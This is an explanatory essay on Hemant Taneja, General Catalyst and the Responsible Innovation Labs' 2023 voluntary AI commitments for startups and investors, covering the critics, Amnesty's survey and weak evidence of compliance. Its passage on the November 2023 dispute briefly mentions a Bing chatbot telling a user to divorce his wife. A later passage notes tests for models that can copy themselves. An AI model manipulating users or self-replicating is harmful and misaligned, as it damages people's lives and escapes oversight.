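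The robot dog example is fictional, and General Catalyst has no well-documented case of turning down a real company because of its likely effect on society. The firm also has no published contract clause that requires responsible practice, and no portfolio company known for publishing its key consequence indicators (KCIs), the book's measures of harm and benefit to outsiders. Confidentiality explains part of this, since investors rarely announce whom they rejected or on what terms they invested. But the firm could still say how many companies its reviewer assessed in a year, and how many it rejected or asked to change, without naming any of them. In 2021 Taneja promised to share the firm's own journey with responsible innovation, and publishing these figures would do that better than an advertisement.

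### Anthropic, agency and resilience

By 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was General Catalyst's largest investment. Taneja discussed the investment that July with the writer and investor Packy McCormick, in The Transcript Desk's *Hemant Taneja & Packy McCormick on Rethinking Venture in an Era of Concentration*. He had once said that funding the developers of the most advanced models was not for him, because their products might become interchangeable. He changed his mind when he saw how quickly a few of them were pulling ahead, and General Catalyst invested when Anthropic was valued at $60 billion.

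Taneja gives two reasons for investing in Anthropic. He bet that Claude would become a successful product in its own right, and he says his firm looked for AI companies with "the right values". He concedes that investors who bought into every model developer may do better, so he accepts that choosing by values could cost money. That is a more modest position than the book's claim that investing for returns and investing for good are the same thing. A firm that picks a company for the values it already has does not need to change the company, but its choice affects the rest of the industry only if other investors stop funding companies with worse values.

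In the interview, Taneja's main worry is now that a handful of companies will supply everything AI makes possible while ordinary people lose control over their own lives. He imagines telling five million truck drivers that they will live 40 years longer, but that their jobs are gone and they will live on a stipend. General Catalyst holds a large stake in one of the companies that could cause this concentration, and Taneja says openly that he admires and invests in such companies. He proposes helping other companies grow large enough to compete, and supporting open models and national AI industries.

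In this newer language, Taneja still makes the compounding argument that society lets a company grow for decades only if the company serves society. He says AI has to spread opportunity because "society will not allow us to do it any other way", and warns that public fear could delay the building of AI infrastructure and wipe out investors' money. But he also says capital will eventually push through resistance. If so, the public can delay a harmful technology but not stop it, and investors who can wait have less reason to seek the public's consent.

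"Resilience" is now the word Taneja uses most. His official General Catalyst biography, *Hemant Taneja*, describes his work as applying AI to produce "abundance and resilience". In October 2026 he and the McKinsey consultant Bob Sternfels published *Anthropic and General Catalyst* (2026), an essay in *Fortune* arguing that stock markets account for what a company spends to prepare for shocks, but not for what the preparation is worth. They look for resilience in a company's demand, supply chain, financing and the wider systems around it.

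Most of the essay concerns a company's ability to survive. It praises the oil company Aramco for building spare pipelines and storage that kept oil flowing during the Iran war. By the standards of *Intended Consequences*, Aramco's effect on the climate would also matter. The essay does consider effects on others when it discusses electricity. AI data centres use up spare capacity in the grid, which shifts the risk of failure onto everyone else, and Taneja and Sternfels say that the most resilient companies will invest in such systems. They don't explain why a company would pay for spare capacity that its competitors could use for free, so by the book's standards they offer an intention without a mechanism.

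General Catalyst also gained more direct influence over startups when it bought Summa Health, a hospital system in Akron, Ohio. About eight of its portfolio companies now install their AI products there. Taneja says the hospitals use only proven products. A founder who wants Summa's business cannot avoid that condition by finding another investor, so General Catalyst may be able to demand more as the owner of a customer than as a shareholder. But it also profits when Summa buys from its portfolio companies, which gives it a reason to set a low standard.

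Taneja's third quarterly review of 2026 describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by acting selfishly. As General Catalyst summarises it, nations and AI developers keep racing because trust is low and none can risk falling behind. Investors are in much the same position when a promising founder refuses their conditions. Each might hold firm if it trusted the others to do so, but it has little reason to trust them while they all keep private which deals they have turned down.

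## The 2023 AI commitments and the case for norms over heavy regulation

A law would bind every startup at once, whereas founders can avoid the standards of a few willing investors by taking another firm's money. Taneja still wants norms to come first, partly because he thinks regulators would learn little about AI by inspecting the servers it runs on. He makes that point in an essay for General Catalyst, where he adds that voters choose politicians for their skill at governing, not their knowledge of technology.

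Jon Zieger is less hostile to rules than Taneja. He says many companies would welcome clear rules but expect vague ones, so better drafting would answer his objection, though not Taneja's. A startup can plan for a rule that requires a particular test before each release, but it can't be sure how to comply with one that requires only "appropriate" care.

### Governance first, regulation later

Neither Taneja nor Responsible Innovation Labs opposes all regulation. At a Washington Post event after the commitments came out, Taneja said his interest was "much more about governance, self-regulation, and re-establishing trust", according to MeriTalk. Internal governance is the set of rules a company makes for itself, such as who must approve a product before release, while regulation is what the law requires of it. Taneja wants companies to start with governance while lawmakers learn. He would then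 apply regulation at the "application layer", to products such as hiring tools or medical assistants, and not to the general-purpose models underneath.

His partners were less clear about where this should lead. Responsible Innovation Labs' summer 2023 plan aimed to help "inform and build space for" evidence-based regulation. A Commerce Department official called such commitments a possible "bridge to regulation" in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), but the article also lists heading off top-down rules as an aim. A company can want both if going first earns it a better law. But if its pledge delays the law, the company loses one of the main reasons to keep it.

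Events in 2026 have weakened Taneja's point about access. In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

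An official with access to a model can put thousands of test questions to it and study the answers. Access therefore depends more on what governments demand and companies allow than on the nature of the technology. It is harder to say whether officials have the expertise. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. The six companies will also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

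All of this covers the developers of the largest models but not most startups. A company could build a hiring tool on top of Claude and sell it without any official seeing it, and tests of Claude alone would not show how the tool ranks applicants. Responsible Innovation Labs wrote its commitments for companies like that.

### What the commitments ask for

Responsible Innovation Labs published the voluntary AI commitments on November 14, 2023, with the Responsible AI Protocol, a 15-page guide to carrying them out. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an item from the time in the newsletter Ben's Bites, lists the commitments' five headings. *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, by the business reporter Ben Sherry, describes what the Labs suggested under each.

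| Commitment | What a startup does |
|---|---|
| Secure organisational buy-in | Holds regular meetings where people from every part of the company discuss its use of AI |
| Foster trust through transparency | Considers publishing a statement of its aims and risks, and a "model card" for each new version that describes its uses and safety tests |
| Forecast risks and benefits | Assesses reliability, security, bias and data before building the product |
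| Audit and test to ensure product safety | Tests regularly, monitors errors, involves people in decisions and limits uses it did not plan for |
| Make regular and ongoing improvements | Repeats the forecasts and tests as the product changes, and tells those affected |

The forecasting step is close to what Taneja wanted from a minimum virtuous product. In the earlier example of the biased hiring tool, a startup that followed the steps would list unfair rejection as a risk, find the gap when it tested the tool, and perhaps disclose it on the model card. But the commitments don't set a maximum gap, so the startup could still sell the tool and claim to have kept them.

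Investors promised less, pledging to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage portfolio companies to adopt the commitments, consult the commitments when assessing an AI startup, and foster responsible practice in the companies they fund. An investor could consult the commitments, find that a startup met none of them, and still invest without breaking the pledge. This falls well short of the condition of funding that Zieger had hoped for in 2021.

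Nobody outside the commitments checks whether anyone complies. Gaurab Bansal, the Labs' executive director, expected founders and investors to watch each other, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). A founder would notice if an investor never asked about AI risks, but neither side has much reason to tell anyone else about the other's lapses. An investor who exposes a portfolio company lowers the value of its own stake, and a founder who exposes an investor may need that investor in the next funding round.

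### Three points of confusion

The commitments sounded stricter in October than in November. On October 3, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023) reported that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and implement any improvements. "Submit to" suggests an outside auditor. In the final version, the startup audits itself, and a model card with its safety results is only suggested.

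The Labs may have softened the terms in those six weeks, or the terms may only have been reported differently. In late September, Axios had described a draft that already asked investors only to "consider" the commitments during due diligence and to encourage their companies to do the same. The Labs' summer plan is better evidence that their ambitions shrank. It called the Protocol an "accountability mechanism" and headed the fourth part "Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness". The published heading dropped the word "evidence", which had suggested that companies would have something to show outsiders.

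The Commerce Department's role also confused people. Confino called the plan a joint effort with the department, and Sherry wrote that the two had partnered to develop the Protocol. The department said only that it had provided feedback about its priorities. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended the launch in San Francisco and praised the signatories, but her department did not sign the commitments and does not enforce them. Axios later corrected an article to clarify that the department was not part of the Labs. The error mattered because many critics thought the commitments were a government scheme.

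Reports of how many had signed range from 35 to more than 100. The differences come mostly from who counted and when:

- At the launch, Axios and InvestmentNews put the number of investors at 35. Government Technology used the same figure for "companies and investor groups" together.
- Taneja's announcement that day mentioned more than 35 venture capital firms and more than 15 other companies, so about 50 in all.
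- PYMNTS (2023) and Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol* reported more than 40 venture capital firms. They may have included late signatories or some of the other companies.
- By February 2024 the total had passed 100, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024). The law firm was counting venture capital funds "and others in the technology industry".

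The Labs' tax filing for 2022 also mentions "nearly 100" members and advisers, but that figure includes people who had backed only the older charter, so the number of venture capital firms that signed the AI commitments is probably well below 100.

### The dispute of November 2023

Other investors and founders reacted angrily. Marc Andreessen posted "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*. Erik Torenberg, a podcast host sympathetic to the critics, gave an argument for their position in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*. Andreessen likes to ask what would have happened if a committee in the 1990s had decided who could start a website. The critics feared that the commitments were a "Trojan horse", a reasonable list of good practices that would give some institution the standing, and later the legal power, to decide who may build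 AI. The investor Balaji Srinivasan called the thinking behind the commitments a "philosophy of capitulation".

Torenberg's co-host, Nathan Labenz, had not signed the commitments and disliked pledges in general, but he thought most of the list was ordinary good practice. Labenz found it reasonable to ask for more testing because Microsoft had released a Bing chatbot earlier that year that told a user to divorce his wife. He also thought the critics would bring on the heavy regulation the industry feared, since surveys showed that the public wanted government action on AI and the industry was attacking its own members for writing down good practices. In his announcement, Taneja had also raised the risk of heavier regulation. He described President Biden's recent executive order on AI as largely reporting requirements, but thought it could grow into rules that slowed innovation.

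Both sides were predicting what governments would do. When US oversight tightened in 2026, it fell on the largest developers, most of which had made their own pledges to the White House in 2023. That doesn't match the fear that commitments for startups would lead to licensing requirements for them. It also isn't good evidence that the commitments kept regulators away, since the government had other reasons to begin with the most powerful models.

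Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to the word "ensure" in the fourth commitment, which asks companies to test in order to ensure safety. He replied that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying is likely to make things less safe. He had made the full argument four months earlier, against proposals to license AI models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot rule out every harmful use. It argues that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a restricted service. The few organisations with full access would then gain an enormous advantage, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the model or train their own. Howard would instead regulate how people use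 AI, hold those who cause harm liable, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard is right about the word, because testing can find faults in a general-purpose model but can't prove that it has none. "Assess" would have been more accurate. But most startups sell a product for a particular job, and a company can test a hiring tool thoroughly for hiring even though it couldn't test the underlying model for every use. Howard's essay was also about compulsory rules that might lock people out of powerful models, and a voluntary pledge for startups can't lock anyone out. Howard and Taneja have surprisingly similar views on the law, since both would regulate uses and leave general models alone.

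Other critics worried about open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify) and regulatory capture, where large companies shape rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. PYMNTS reported that some people in AI had pulled out of meetings with venture capital firms over these issues. One chief executive thanked the Labs for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Taneja's colleagues had long feared that ambitious founders would react this way.

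The Labs had intended the commitments to help startups, not to let big companies shape them in their own favor. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the Labs, pointed out that startups don't have the responsible AI teams that big companies have, so they needed guidance written for them. Still, the summer plan lists people from Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic in the working group and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "actively contributing". The fear for open source also had some basis in the text, because a developer can't monitor errors or limit unplanned uses once strangers are running its model on their own computers.

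Taneja answered on November 15, the day after the launch. According to PYMNTS, he stressed that open source was important for competition and security, and promised better ways for the government to hear from founders at every stage, not only from companies with a presence in Washington. He repeated that internal governance is different from regulation, and cited some of the European Union's proposals as examples of bad regulation. He addressed who influences the rules but not what it costs a small company to follow them. He also wanted to keep the best technology out of "anti-democratic hands", which is hard to reconcile with open source because anyone can download an open model.

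PYMNTS also reported complaints that investors lack the skill to audit AI models. Under the commitments, the startup does the testing, but someone at the investment firm still has to judge whether the tests were any good. A firm can get help with this. Radical Ventures, which signed the commitments, developed its framework for assessing AI companies jointly with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre that keeps its model evaluations current. Such help addresses the lack of skill better than anything in the commitments, though Radical may well have developed the framework without them.

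Ben's Bites named vague definitions as one of the main problems. Labenz, who defended the commitments, also noted that readers had to decide for themselves what "appropriate" transparency meant. Zieger had expected vagueness from regulators, but his own organisation had the same difficulty when it tried to write one set of rules for thousands of different startups.

### Amnesty's survey

A month after the launch, human rights groups criticised venture capital firms for doing too little. *Silicon Shadows* (2023), by Amnesty International's US branch and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, examined the ten largest venture capital firms that had invested in generative AI and two startup accelerators, which train and fund very young companies. The researchers searched each firm's website for a commitment to responsible technology, a formal policy, checks before investing and support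 for portfolio companies afterwards. In each area they asked one question about responsible technology and one about human rights, each worth up to two points, for a maximum score of 16.

Nine of the twelve scored zero. Techstars, an accelerator, scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Amnesty sent letters to all twelve in May and again in November, and none replied. The scores therefore measure what firms put on their websites, not how carefully they check investments in private or whether they follow the policies they publish.

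General Catalyst earned three of its six points for the commitments on its website. It got another for having a policy, for which Amnesty's only evidence was the firm's signature on the Labs' AI commitments. It also got a point for checks before investing, although Amnesty's explanation was that the firm had not disclosed whether it made any. Its last point was for working with the Labs to support its companies, again without details. A stricter marker might have given it four points. Insight Partners, which also signed, did better mainly because it described how an outside adviser assesses the environmental and social risks of every new investment. It had been considering such risks since 2015, long before the Labs existed.

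Bessemer Venture Partners, which committed to the Labs' charter in 2022, was among the nine that scored zero. Joining the Labs had evidently not led it to publish anything Amnesty could count. Amnesty wanted firms to write respect for human rights into their term sheets, report publicly on their human rights checks, and sell their stakes when they could not prevent serious harm. Each of those steps would leave a record that an outsider could inspect, unlike the pledge to make "reasonable efforts".

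### Did anyone keep the commitments?

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, predicted in early 2024 that signatories would start asking startups for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans and evidence of oversight. The forecast was plausible, but the firm advises companies on such matters. There is little public evidence that the forecast came true. The Responsible Innovation Labs list of publications, which runs to June 2025, contains no report on how signatories carried out the commitments. No signatory is known for publishing its own report or for changing its investment terms as a result.

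The best available comparison is with the pledges that large AI companies made to the White House from July 2023. Researchers scored those companies on what they had publicly done by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments at least one company got full marks, and on five at least one got nothing. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. This doesn't show that signing changed their behaviour, because the early signers may already have been doing most of what they pledged.

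The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) were also easier to check because they named particular dangers for companies to test for, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that can copy themselves. Reporters and researchers follow these companies closely, and the companies have staff to do the testing. Startups that signed the Labs' looser commitments had fewer people and almost no one watching, so they could easily have a worse record of keeping their promises. A startup with one simple product has much less to test, though.

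Investors can publish this sort of evidence. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) describes how individual companies responded when a coalition of investors contacted them about ethical AI. The coalition decided after three years that it needed to be this open. The Labs could ask each signatory how many AI startups it had assessed against the commitments and what it did when one fell short, then publish the answers.
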